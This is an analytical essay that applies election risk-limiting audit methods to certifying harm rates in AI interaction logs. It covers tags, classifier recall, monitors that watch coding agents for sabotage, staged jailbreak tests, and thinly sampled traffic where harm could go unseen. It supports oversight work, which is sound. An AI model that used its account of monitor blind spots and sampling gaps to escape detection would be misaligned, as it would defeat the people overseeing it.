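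SOBA loses the smaller samples that targeting allows, because cards without a small contest dilute the sample for that contest. It also still needs independent counts, because a ballot missing from the file can't be drawn. Benaloh and colleagues therefore assume that ballot accounting has confirmed the totals. If the file has as many entries as there are ballots but omits one ballot, some entry must match no ballot, and the auditors treat that entry as a vote for the runner-up if they draw it.

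### Cards whose contents nobody knows

Sometimes the system can't identify which contests are on a particular card, as with San Francisco's piles of in-person votes. Stark's *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* presents ONEAudit, a method for auditing such piles.

The auditors give every card in a pile the same made-up record, equal to the pile's reported average. Suppose a precinct reports 900 votes for Alice and 100 for Bob. Alice's lead is 800 votes over 1,000 cards, so each card gets a record of 0.8 votes for Alice. That record understates Alice's lead by 0.2 votes if the card shows a vote for Alice, and overstates it by 1.8 if the card shows a vote for Bob. If the precinct's totals are correct, these differences cancel out across the pile. The audit is valid because the total error in Alice's lead is the same for any set of records that adds up to the reported totals.

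The made-up records are less accurate for individual cards, so the sample has to be larger. In Stark's example, half of 20,000 cards have their own records. The rest come from ten precincts, five favouring Alice by 900 to 100 and five favouring Bob by the same margin. The audit needs a sample of about 800 cards, compared with 125 if every card had an accurate record and 2,300 in a polling audit. If the precincts split 990 to 10, the precinct average is nearly right for almost every card and the sample falls to about 170.

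When a pile contains cards of several styles, the sample grows further, because every card in the pile has to join the pool for every contest in it. rlauxe's *OneAudit Use Cases*, last updated in January 2026, estimates the cost by simulating an error-free audit of San Francisco's 2024 election:

| What the auditors know about the in-person cards | Average number of cards to read | Range over ten trials |
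|---|---|---|
| The record for each card | 1,592 | One trial only |
| The contests on each card, but not its record | 5,442 | 2,726 to 11,926 |
| Only which pile each card is in | 13,409 | 3,368 to 30,049 |

Only the last row describes what San Francisco can do. About 14% of its records belong to piles, which makes the average sample more than eight times as large. In Boulder County, where about 3% of ballots were in pools, the sample grows by only 22% in the same simulation, from 4,800 cards to 5,857. The San Francisco average is rough because it comes from ten trials with widely varying results, and a better choice of statistical test might reduce it. Stark expected better tuning to cut the ONEAudit sample for a 2022 contest in Georgia from 1,380 cards to 700 or fewer.

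If each ballot has three cards and all of them go into the same pile, two-thirds of the cards in that pile won't contain a given contest. If auditors counted each of these as a vote for the loser (a score of 0 in Stark's system), they could confirm almost no winners. They have to count them as blanks (a score of 1/2), but this removes the penalty that protected the audit from the cards swapped in from another city.

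A score of 1/2 is safe if the pool includes every card that could contain the contest, and auditors need evidence of this from outside the voting system. It is hard to decide when a pile counts as mixed. If a single odd card is enough, that card changes the score of every card in the pile but adds only one card to the pool. A dishonest official could also call a uniform pile mixed to get the milder score, and it isn't obvious how auditors would detect this.

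### The compliance audit

Phantoms protect against errors in the lists that describe the paper ballots, but not against tampering with the ballots themselves. If someone replaces 200 ballots with forgeries, the number of cards is still correct and the auditors will read the forged votes as real ones.

Officials therefore need a separate check, the compliance audit, to establish that the ballots are complete and unaltered. Benaloh and colleagues describe two main tasks in this audit. Officials examine the chain of custody for signs that anyone could have lost, added, altered or substituted ballots. They also account for each type of ballot by checking that the number printed equals the number that came back voted, unvoted or spoiled. This accounting also supplies or confirms the independent counts.

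Bañuelos and Stark describe a risk-limiting audit without strong evidence of an accurate paper record as "mere theater". Officials must find strong evidence that people followed the procedures, and finding no evidence of violations is not enough. If they can show that only a few ballots could have gone missing or been altered, the audit can still go ahead, but the auditors must make the most pessimistic assumption about those ballots.

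Some elections can't pass a compliance audit. In Carteret County, North Carolina, a programming error in 2004 permanently destroyed more than 4,000 electronic votes, which put the outcome of a statewide contest in doubt. An independent count can reveal such a loss, but no audit can recover the votes. Benaloh and colleagues argue that if an election fails its compliance audit, officials should declare no winner and hold the election again. They acknowledge that many states' laws appear to treat a full hand count of the surviving ballots as the correct result, even when officials know that someone has tampered with them.

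## What targeted sampling would save on AI logs if the tags were perfect

Election auditors can tolerate errors in their card-style data because they can use an independent count to work out how many cards could be missing. Log auditors have no such count, so this section starts with the best case, in which the metadata flag every harmful interaction.

### Matching the two audits

A tag is any piece of metadata in the log about an interaction, such as the product, the tools called or an inferred topic. Suppose the harm is an AI agent deleting a user's files without permission. The agent must call a tool that can delete files, so the auditor can set aside every interaction without such a call. The remaining interactions are the tagged set, and those set aside are the untagged set. With perfect tags, the untagged set contains no harm of this kind.

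| Election audit | Log audit |
|---|---|
| Ballot card | Logged interaction |
| Contest | Category of harm |
| Card-style data | Tags |
| Cards that list the contest | Tagged set |
| Wrong cast-vote record | Harmful interaction that the developer counts as harmless |
| Winner's lead in votes | Gap between the harm limit and the actual number of harmful interactions |
| Full hand count | Reading the whole tagged set |

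The row for the lead is the loosest match. Election officials know the reported lead before the audit and can calculate from it how many wrong records would overturn the result. A log auditor doesn't know how many interactions are harmful, so the sample size depends on the harm limit. The gap between that limit and the actual number of harmful interactions affects only how likely the log is to pass.

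A developer can narrow this difference by disclosing the harmful interactions it already knows about. If it discloses 100, the auditor counts them against the limit of 1,000, removes them from the pool and has to rule out 900 more. Without targeting, this takes about 33,300 readings instead of 29,956, but the known cases can no longer appear in the sample and make a true claim fail. If there are no other harmful interactions, the log is certain to pass, compared with a chance of about 74% without the disclosure.

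No published audit of AI logs appears to draw its sample the way a card-style audit does, so the case for doing so is an argument, not an established practice. But auditors clearly need a method like it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates how many transcripts of AI agents taking a test people must read to rule out a given rate of violations. If readers miss half of the violations in the transcripts, ruling out a 5% rate takes about 119 transcripts in which they find none. The paper adds that very low rates are practically impossible to rule out without an extremely large sample.

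Some proposals come close to election-style targeted sampling of AI logs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests choosing some audits of AI-produced research at random or by organisational unit. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy expect large audits of deployed systems to need software that filters out data the audit doesn't cover, and warn that the filtering will introduce errors. Outside AI, Shekhar and Xu's *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) applies the election method to company accounts, where auditors use side information about each transaction to decide which ones to check.

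"Targeted sampling" can also mean choosing cases to balance positives and negatives. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) compared an AI system's labels with a person's on 644 chatbot responses, chosen partly for this balance because the problems being studied are rare. The paper notes that the 92.4% agreement doesn't describe accuracy in the wider population. Researchers can't certify a rate from such a sample unless they correct for how they chose it.

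### The ideal saving

Let *T* be the number of interactions in the tagged set and *H* the harm limit. If the claim is false, the log contains at least *H* harmful interactions, and with perfect tags they are all in the tagged set. A random draw from that set then finds harm with a probability of at least *H*/*T*. The formula for a clean sample becomes

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *H*/*T*) ≈ 3*T* / *H*.

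The size of the whole log has dropped out. For a fixed harm limit, the work is proportional to the size of the tagged set. In the running example, with 10 million interactions, a limit of 1,000 and no harm found in the sample, the figures are:

| Tagged share of the log | Interactions in the tagged set | Harmful share to rule out | Interactions to read | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
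| 100% | 10,000,000 | 0.01% | 29,956 | 499 hours |
| 50% | 5,000,000 | 0.02% | 14,978 | 250 hours |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 2% | 200,000 | 0.5% | 598 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10% | 29 | 29 minutes |

The 598 in the fourth row is the same sample as for an election with a 1% margin.

Tagged shares this small are plausible for some harms. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Suppose a log of 10 million tool calls had the same share, and the harm in question was an irreversible action that the user hadn't authorised. The tagged set would hold 80,000 calls, and the auditor would have to read 239 of them. Claude classified the calls in the study, however, so real tags of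 this kind would contain mistakes.

Targeting doesn't make a true claim harder to certify. If the log contains 100 harmful interactions, the chance of a clean sample is still about 74%, because the auditor makes fewer draws but each is more likely to turn up a harmful interaction. Allowing one harmful interaction in the sample raises the chance of certifying the claim to about 92%, as before. If 10% of the log is tagged, this rule takes about 4,740 readings instead of 47,400.

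### A limit on the number or a limit on the rate

All of this saving comes from the wording of the developer's claim that the whole log contains fewer than 1,000 harmful interactions. Targeting keeps the 1,000 threshold but applies it to a smaller set of interactions, so a false claim is easier to catch.

Suppose the developer claims instead that the harmful rate within the tagged set is below 0.01%. The number of harmful interactions allowed now shrinks with the set. In a tagged set of 1 million, the limit is 100, so the auditor again has to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 and again needs a sample of about 30,000. The sample can be much smaller only when the set is small. In a set of 10,000, 0.01% is one interaction, so the developer is claiming that none are harmful. If one were harmful, the auditor would have to read 9,500 of the 10,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

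The claim that takes fewer readings to certify can provide almost no assurance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a log of 10 million messages, that would be 5,000. If the audit is looking for dangerous replies to these messages, reading 14 of the replies and finding none dangerous is enough to certify that there are fewer than 1,000, because that claim is false only if at least a fifth of the replies are dangerous. The certificate would be valid even if there were 999 dangerous replies to people who may be suicidal.

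OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 1,000 messages in the same log. The claim would then be false only if all 1,000 replies were harmful, so one harmless reply would prove it true.

Elections don't have this weakness because the votes determine how many errors matter, which was 50 in the mayoral race with a 100-vote lead. For the AI log, someone has to choose the limit of 1,000, and a limit that seems strict for the whole log may be very lax for a small category. Each category therefore needs a limit that suits the number of people exposed to it. A limit on the number makes sense for judging the total damage, but a person who turns to a chatbot in a crisis has more reason to care about the rate among people in the same position.

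A third way to word the limit is as a share of the whole log, but this lets the developer loosen it by adding harmless traffic. If the developer adds 10 million automated status checks to the original 10 million interactions, a 0.01% limit rises from 1,000 interactions to 2,000. With a tagged set of 1 million, the required sample falls from 2,995 to 1,497, although nobody is any safer. Fixing the limit as a number, or as a share of the tagged set, prevents this.

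The denominator can be something other than the number of log entries. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of *views* that go to content breaking its rules, because one post may get many views and another none. Similarly, when an AI system drafts a notice that a company sends to thousands of customers, the log may hold a single interaction even though many more people are affected.

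### Several categories from one sample

An auditor will usually want to check for more than one kind of harm. Consistent sampling works for interactions as it does for ballot cards. Each interaction gets one random number, which Rivest (2018) calls a "ticket number" in *Consistent Sampling with Replacement*.

Suppose 1 million interactions are tagged for damaging commands and 500,000 for leaks of private data, with 300,000 tagged for both. Each category has a harm limit of 1,000. Separate samples would take 2,995 and 1,497 readings, a total of 4,492. With shared ticket numbers, about 898 interactions count towards both categories, which reduces the total to about 3,594. A reader has to check those 898 for both kinds of harm, so each may take longer.

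Both samples are 0.3% of their tagged sets because the sample size is about 3*T*/*H*, which is a fraction 3/*H* of *T*. Categories with the same harm limit therefore have the same threshold, whatever the size of their tagged sets, and the shared sample is 0.3% of all interactions with at least one of the tags. That pool grows as the auditor adds categories. Once it covers the whole log, the sample is back to about 30,000 and targeting saves nothing.

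Targeting can still help with a broad audit if some categories have stricter limits than others, which is the closest parallel in log auditing to a close local race in an election. Suppose the limit is 1,000 for harm of any kind in the whole log but only 100 for leaks of private data. Without tags, the auditor would need 299,572 readings to check the stricter limit. With perfect tags, the auditor reads 3% of the 500,000 interactions that could contain a leak and 0.3% of everything else, about 43,400 in total.

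The auditor also has to decide whether the 5% risk limit applies to each category separately or to the whole audit. If it applies to each category, the chance of issuing at least one false certificate could reach 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, with 20 false claims and independent samples. Giving each category a risk limit of 0.25% would bring that chance back to 5%, but would double every sample.

A single certificate that *every* category is within its limit needs no such adjustment. If it is false, at least one category is over its limit, and that category has at most a 5% chance of passing. *RiLACS* (2021) describes the same rule for elections with several candidates, where the audit stops only when the evidence shows that each reported winner beat each reported loser.

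Checking categories together may also take less work. *Auditing a collection of races simultaneously* (Stark, 2009) gives an example with three overlapping races and a risk limit of 25%. Separate audits would examine about 28,000 ballots to limit the chance of any uncorrected mistake, or about 18,600 to limit the risk only race by race. A joint audit based on the largest error in each batch of ballots gives the stronger guarantee with about 11,400. Much of that saving comes from counting several races each time officials open a batch, so a log audit of single interactions might gain less.

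Three categories certified separately as having fewer than 1,000 harmful interactions each could still have almost 3,000 in total. But if the limits are equal and the whole sample contains no harmful interactions, the auditor can also certify that the total is below 1,000. With equal limits, each harmful interaction in any category has the same 0.3% chance of selection, so if there were 1,000 or more in total, the chance of finding none would be at most 5%.

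This stronger conclusion no longer holds if the auditor allows one harmful interaction per category. If all three categories pass under that rule, the auditor can conclude only that the total is below about 1,360, at 5% risk. Adding up the categories can also count the same interaction twice because, as OpenAI notes, some messages show signs of more than one type of risk.

### Replies, conversations, sessions and accounts

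A logged interaction could be a single reply, a whole conversation, everything an agent does in one session, or all the activity on one account, and whether a claim is true can depend on which of these is used.

Suppose the 10 million interactions are replies, in 1 million conversations of ten replies each, and 900 of the replies are harmful. The harmful rate is 0.009% of replies, just under a limit of 0.01%. If the 900 are all in different conversations, 0.09% of conversations contain harm, which is nine times the limit. If they make up all the replies in 90 conversations, the rate per conversation is 0.009%. If each account receives 50 replies and no account receives more than one harmful reply, the rate per account is 0.45%.

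OpenAI's estimates show a gap of this kind, with possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. A claim that the rate is below 0.05% would therefore be true of messages and false of users. These figures describe what users write, not harmful replies.

Sampling whole conversations takes as much reading as sampling single replies. To certify that fewer than 1,000 of the 1 million conversations contain harm, the auditor must draw 2,995 conversations, which hold 29,950 replies. But the auditor sees each reply in context, which matters for harms that build up over many replies or that nobody could recognise from one reply.

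Larger units can, however, make the tags less useful. A conversation counts as tagged if any of its replies is tagged. If 10% of replies are tagged and they are scattered at random, about 65% of ten-reply conversations will be tagged. The auditor then has to draw about 1,950 conversations, which saves about a third of the sample instead of nine-tenths. If the tagged replies cluster in the same conversations, as they would when the tag identifies the product, the tagged share stays at 10% and the full saving remains. Election auditors avoid the problem because they draw single ballot cards.

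Sampling agents' individual tool calls gives the most weight to the longest tasks. A session with 100 tool calls is 100 times as likely to appear in the sample as a session with one. Anthropic acknowledges this effect in its own sample, which overrepresents long software tasks with many repeated edits. It could study complete sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but it has no reliable way to link separate requests from customers who build agents on its models. An auditor who wanted to certify a rate per session for that customer traffic couldn't list the sessions to sample from.

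## What tags AI logs carry and how well they locate harm

A sample of 598 interactions, or 239 tool calls, is enough only if the tags mark every harmful interaction. Whether real tags mark nearly all of them depends on the tags' source and the kind of harm.

### Structural and inferred tags

A structural tag is something the system records as it runs, such as the product, the model version, the account type, the tools an agent called, or the files and web addresses it accessed. An inferred tag comes from a classifier, software that uses the content of an interaction to predict its topic, the user's intent or whether it breaks the developer's rules.

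*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that attaches both kinds of tag to conversations with Claude. Software counts the turns in each conversation, and Claude reads it to identify the topic.

An auditor can sometimes check an inferred tag against a structural one. In its research on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic compared a classifier's labels with telemetry, the automatic record of what the program did. More than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in the telemetry. This tests for false alarms, but testing for misses requires the share of sessions with code changes that the classifier labelled correctly.

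Some tags fall between the two kinds. Anthropic looks for known images of child sexual abuse by comparing each file's hash (a digital fingerprint) with a list. This takes little guesswork, but it can't find unlisted images. From January to June 2026, Anthropic sent the US child-protection centre NCMEC 12,614 reports from hash matches and another 2,018 from a classifier that looks for unlisted material.

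### Why an inferred tag differs from card-style data

Officials decide which contests go on a ballot card before anyone votes, because the law assigns contests to districts and the printer needs the list. The card's style therefore doesn't depend on how someone votes or whether a machine later misreads the vote. A faulty voting system can still list the wrong cards, but the independent count limits how many it could have left out.

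An inferred tag is a guess about the same content the audit is supposed to judge, so whatever makes an interaction harmful can also make the classifier miss it. If a request for dangerous instructions, disguised as a harmless one, gets past the AI system's safeguards, it may well get past the classifier too, especially if both are versions of the same model. These safeguard failures would then be left in the untagged set.

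*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of classifiers on about 7,000 attempts to get dangerous information out of Claude. Two classifiers of the same type tended to flag the same attempts, and combining them brought only a modest improvement. Pairing one of them with a probe, which reads the internal activity of the model it monitors, worked better because their errors overlapped less.

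Errors can also be biased in one direction. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier rated the content as less serious than it was.

### Harms that a structural tag can enclose

A structural tag is reliable when the harm can't happen without an event the system records. For example, an agent needs a tool call to delete a file, so a complete log will include that call whether the agent misunderstood the user or tried to hide what it was doing.

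However, the tag has to cover every route to the harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) mentions that Claude Code can run code indirectly by changing a file that the user's editing program then executes automatically. An auditor who tagged only commands would miss this, so the tag must also cover file edits. In a coding agent's log, the tagged set could then include nearly every session. Tags for narrower categories, such as irreversible actions, usually have to be inferred, because someone must interpret the command.

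Dangerous advice, deception and encouragement of self-harm require only text, so they can appear in any conversation. If an AI system tells a user to run a destructive command and the user runs it, the log may contain no tool call. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across several messages or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation. Structural tags can rule out little for these harms except traffic that no person reads, such as automated status checks.

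Structural tags are also the only ones an outsider might be able to count independently. When an agent posts code to another company's website, that company has its own record of the request, much as a pollbook records voters separately from the voting machines.

### Why misses are hard to count

Recall is the share of harmful interactions that are tagged, and precision is the share of tagged interactions that are harmful. OpenAI explains that anyone using a classifier for rare events has to accept some false alarms to get useful recall, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

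Suppose a log of 10 million interactions contains 1,000 harmful ones, and a classifier has 90% recall but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless interactions. It flags 900 harmful interactions and about 100,000 harmless ones, so roughly 1 flag in 112 is correct. A reviewer can estimate this precision by reading a few thousand flagged interactions.

The 100 harmful interactions that the classifier missed are scattered among 9.9 million others. A reviewer would have to read about 99,000 unflagged interactions, on average, to find one. Developers therefore tend to estimate recall indirectly, either by inventing harmful cases and counting how many the classifier catches, or by comparing its flags with those from another model or their own employees.

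### Classifiers tested on staged attacks

Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons are among the best documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one version of their classifiers to block help with chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from free and paying users of Claude.ai. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which the paper treats as false alarms. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a sample of this size would contain half a harmful conversation on average, too few to measure how often the classifier misses them.

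To measure misses, the researchers put together 5,681 attempts to get past the safeguards, using methods left out of the classifier's training. The attempts all concerned the same ten questions about chemical weapons. The guarded system blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers.

An earlier prototype of the classifiers shows that high recall can mean refusing much ordinary traffic. Anthropic recruited people to attack the prototype and later re-ran a sample of their prompts. The prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only its usual training and 0.5% of the time once the classifiers were added, so the classifiers stopped about 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. An auditor who used those refusals as a tag would tag almost half the log.

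Later versions flag far less traffic. Throughout December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran a two-stage system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", a trial in which the classifiers score traffic without blocking it. A probe that needs little compute checked everything and passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. In a log of 10 million interactions, that would leave 550,000 after the first stage and 5,000 after the second. If either set were certain to contain all the harm, an auditor could certify the limit of 1,000 by reading 1,647 interactions from the larger set or 14 from the smaller one.

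The trial on real traffic doesn't show whether either set contains all the harm, because the 0.05% flag rate counts correct flags and false alarms but not misses. The evidence about misses comes from people who made about 198,000 attempts to attack the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, which the paper defines as a method that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions.

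That result suggests that a working attack is hard to find. It doesn't measure recall on real traffic, which depends on how many people have a working attack and how often they use it.

In 2025, Anthropic described how slower, more thorough classifiers could search past traffic for successful attacks and measure how often people discovered new ones. Anthropic writes in the *Risk Report* that it has since given this less priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on.

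### Monitors for coding agents

Anthropic also monitors its own employees' use of Claude Code for signs that the model is sabotaging their work. For more than 90% of employees, a supervisor based on Claude Opus 4.5 examines at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands, along with the actions that led up to them. The material is selected by a structural tag, and the supervisor then adds an inferred tag.

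The supervisor flags about 10,000 cases a week. A second Claude model discards common types of false alarm, and other software summarises the rest. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic found no action in real use that would contribute significantly to the dangers it was looking for.

Anthropic measured the supervisor's recall only on cases that people or models had constructed:

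| Test cases | Number | Share that the supervisor caught |
|---|---|---|
| Invented sessions with subtle attacks | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks generated by a model, from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks from another group of outside researchers | 46 | 98% |
| Real sessions that someone had edited to include sabotage | 5 | 100% |

The last row is the closest to real use, but it has only five cases. A supervisor that caught only 55% of such cases would still catch all five about 5% of the time. The figures also cover only the supervisor. Anthropic didn't test the second model, which might discard real cases along with the false alarms.

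OpenAI has a similar monitor for its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it. OpenAI looked for misses by checking the cases that employees had reported themselves, and the monitor had flagged every one. This check could overstate the monitor's recall because employees and the monitor don't detect problems independently. Both are more likely to catch blatant misbehaviour than subtle sabotage, which could escape both.

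Classifiers also miss harm in traffic they don't scan. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a gap, which Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers for biological weapons did not work on the platforms that outside contractors use to give feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything suspicious. An auditor who sampled only flagged interactions would never have drawn one of these exchanges, although counting flags by platform might have exposed the gap.

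Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had typed on those platforms. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attacks by testers. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the testers' transcripts, and found no clear misuse. Reading flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms, but not misuse that Claude Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

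### Clio and its successor

Clio gives a broad picture of how people use Claude. Claude summarises each conversation in a sample, software groups similar summaries into clusters, and Claude writes a title and description for each cluster. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. At that rate, tagging a log of 10 million would cost about $4,900.

For the main study, Anthropic randomly sampled 1 million conversations from free and Pro users of Claude.ai. It left out business customers and anyone using Claude through the API, the interface for other companies' software. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations, and Clio discarded clusters with too few conversations or accounts. In safety investigations, Anthropic keeps the small clusters, includes some API traffic, and allows a few authorised employees to read suspicious conversations.

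The paper reports that Clio sorted conversations into the right category 94% of the time in a test on 19,476 invented transcripts whose topics the researchers knew in advance. This figure measures how well Clio recognises topics, not how well it finds harm, since a conversation about an ordinary topic can contain a harmful reply.

The same paper is unusual in looking for misses on real traffic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper treats these ratings as the truth and compares them, cluster by cluster, with the flags from Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. The correlation was 0.71, but there were large gaps. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for an "uncensored" novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive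 themes. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also flagged harmless conversations about job applications and about the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons.

The 60% and 31% only approximate recall, because some conversations in each cluster may have been harmless. The ground truth came from another Claude model, so the comparison can't reveal harm that both that model and the classifiers missed. Still, it suggests that recall varies so much across kinds of content that a single average could mislead an auditor.

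Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent. It also isn't suited to finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. A claim about 1 interaction in 10,000 may concern that kind of event.

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and has begun to run it for outside researchers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a trial with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The trial again left out API traffic and business customers. The researchers received only summaries and counts, after Anthropic had removed or redacted 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed for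 each group.

The appendix warns against using these clusters to measure how common a harm is. When asked to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing is wrong. The descriptions also tend to be exaggerated, so agreeing with a user can be described as "uncritical sycophancy". The original accuracy tests covered only topics, not labels that judge Claude's behaviour or a user's emotional state, which are the labels a harm audit would need most.

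A conversation can also belong to only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. The cluster may not mention all of them. If someone asks for help with a spreadsheet and later mentions wanting to die, an auditor who samples from a mental-health cluster may never see the conversation.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress

OpenAI's October 2025 figures come from tags meant to measure how common something is. The company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, possibly including some of the same people, and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

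The estimates describe ChatGPT's real traffic, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the messages it examined. Its system flagged conversations using definitions that outside mental-health experts had reviewed. The company gives no figure for recall or precision and warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

Without those figures, the true rate could be well above or below the estimate. Suppose the 0.01% for psychosis and mania is the uncorrected share of messages flagged. If half the flags are false alarms and the system catches every real case, the true rate is 0.005%. If there are no false alarms but the system catches only a quarter of the real cases, it is 0.04%.

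Even with accurate flags, someone would have to judge ChatGPT's replies to find harm. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses, and they agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. These reviews compared models on difficult cases and did not estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model's responses met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time. OpenAI chose the test cases because earlier models handled them badly, and notes that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The 9% failure rate therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the 5,000 messages with suicidal signs in a log of 10 million got a bad reply.

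For real traffic, OpenAI reports only a change, an estimated 65% drop in unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm. That estimate can be right even if the system misses many conversations, as long as those improved as much as the ones it finds. An auditor who wants to certify how many replies were harmful needs the actual rate and the system's recall.

The main types of tag compare as follows:

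| Tag | What it can enclose | How it errs | Could an outsider count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, model version or account type | Harm that can occur only in that product, model or group of accounts | Wrong settings, or traffic that bypasses the usual logging | Partly, from customers' bills or their own usage records |
| Tool called | Unauthorised actions that need that tool | The agent reaches the same result by another route, or the log omits calls | Sometimes, if another company runs the tool and keeps records |
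| File or web address touched | Unauthorised access to that file or site | Indirect access, or a different name for the same file or site | Sometimes, from the site's own records |
| Match with a list of known material | Copies of listed material | It misses anything new or altered | No. The list doesn't reveal how many copies people upload |
| Inferred topic | Harm that occurs only in conversations on that topic | It misses second topics, disguised requests and signs spread over many messages | No |
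| Suspected breach of the rules | In principle, any harm the classifier can recognise | False alarms, and misses that may cluster in the most harmful or best-disguised cases | No |

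## What incomplete tags do to the saving

With perfect tags, an auditor can certify the running example by reading 598 interactions from a 2% tagged set. If the tags may have missed an unknown amount of harm, the entire saving disappears, and the auditor can recover it only by learning something about the untagged set from another source.

### Both sets need the same sampling rate

The log has 200,000 tagged interactions and 9.8 million untagged ones. As before, the auditor certifies the claim only if the sample contains no harm.

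Suppose the claim is false and the log contains 1,000 harmful interactions, of which *a* are tagged and 1,000 − *a* are untagged. If the auditor reads a fraction *f* of the tagged set and a fraction *g* of the untagged set, the chance of missing all the harm is about

e^−(*a f* + (1,000 − *a*) *g*).

To keep this chance at 5% or less, the sum in brackets must be at least 3. The auditor doesn't know *a*, so the sample has to be large enough for the worst case. If the auditor reads a larger fraction of the tagged set than of the untagged set, the worst case is *a* = 0, with all the harm untagged. The sum is then 1,000*g*, however much of the tagged set the auditor reads. If the auditor reads a larger fraction of the untagged set, the worst case is that all the harm is tagged. The auditor must therefore read at least 3/1,000, or 0.3%, of each set.

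The auditor would have to read about 600 tagged and 29,360 untagged interactions, the same total as without tags. Reading more tagged interactions doesn't help, because an auditor who read all 200,000 of them and found no harm would still have to read 29,357 untagged ones.

More generally, if an auditor reads a random fraction *g* of a set and finds no harm, the set could still hold about 3/*g* harmful interactions, whatever its size. For example, Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude and samples some kinds of traffic far more heavily than others. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists the sampling rates for one of the monitors. The last column below shows how much harm could remain if the monitor found none, assuming it detects all the harm in the traffic it examines.

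| Internal traffic | Share examined | Harmful interactions that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially damaging tool calls by common coding agents | 25% | about 10 |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| All other traffic | 0.02%, not consistently | about 15,000 |

A second monitor covers some of this traffic more fully, so actual coverage is better than these rates suggest. Sampling coding agents heavily makes sense if the worst damage could occur there. But it does almost nothing to tighten the upper bound on the total number of harmful interactions, because that bound depends on the most thinly sampled traffic.

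### What a token check buys

An auditor who suspects the tags are incomplete might read the 598 tagged interactions and 1,000 untagged ones. If none of the 1,000 is harmful, the untagged set could still contain up to about 29,300 harmful interactions at 95% confidence, which is 29 times the harm limit. Finding none in 10,000 would reduce this to about 2,900, still almost three times the limit.

A check of this size usually finds no harmful interactions even when the claim is false. If the untagged set contains 1,000 harmful interactions, the chance that 1,000 readings will include none of them is about 90%. If it contains 10,000, the chance is still about 36%. The check can detect only a large failure. If 1% of the untagged set were harmful, it would almost certainly find at least one harmful interaction.

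### Why election audits escape this

Election auditors can allow for unlisted ballot cards because an independent count, based on records of who voted, limits how many there could be. The auditors use placeholder records, called phantoms, to represent those cards in the sample.

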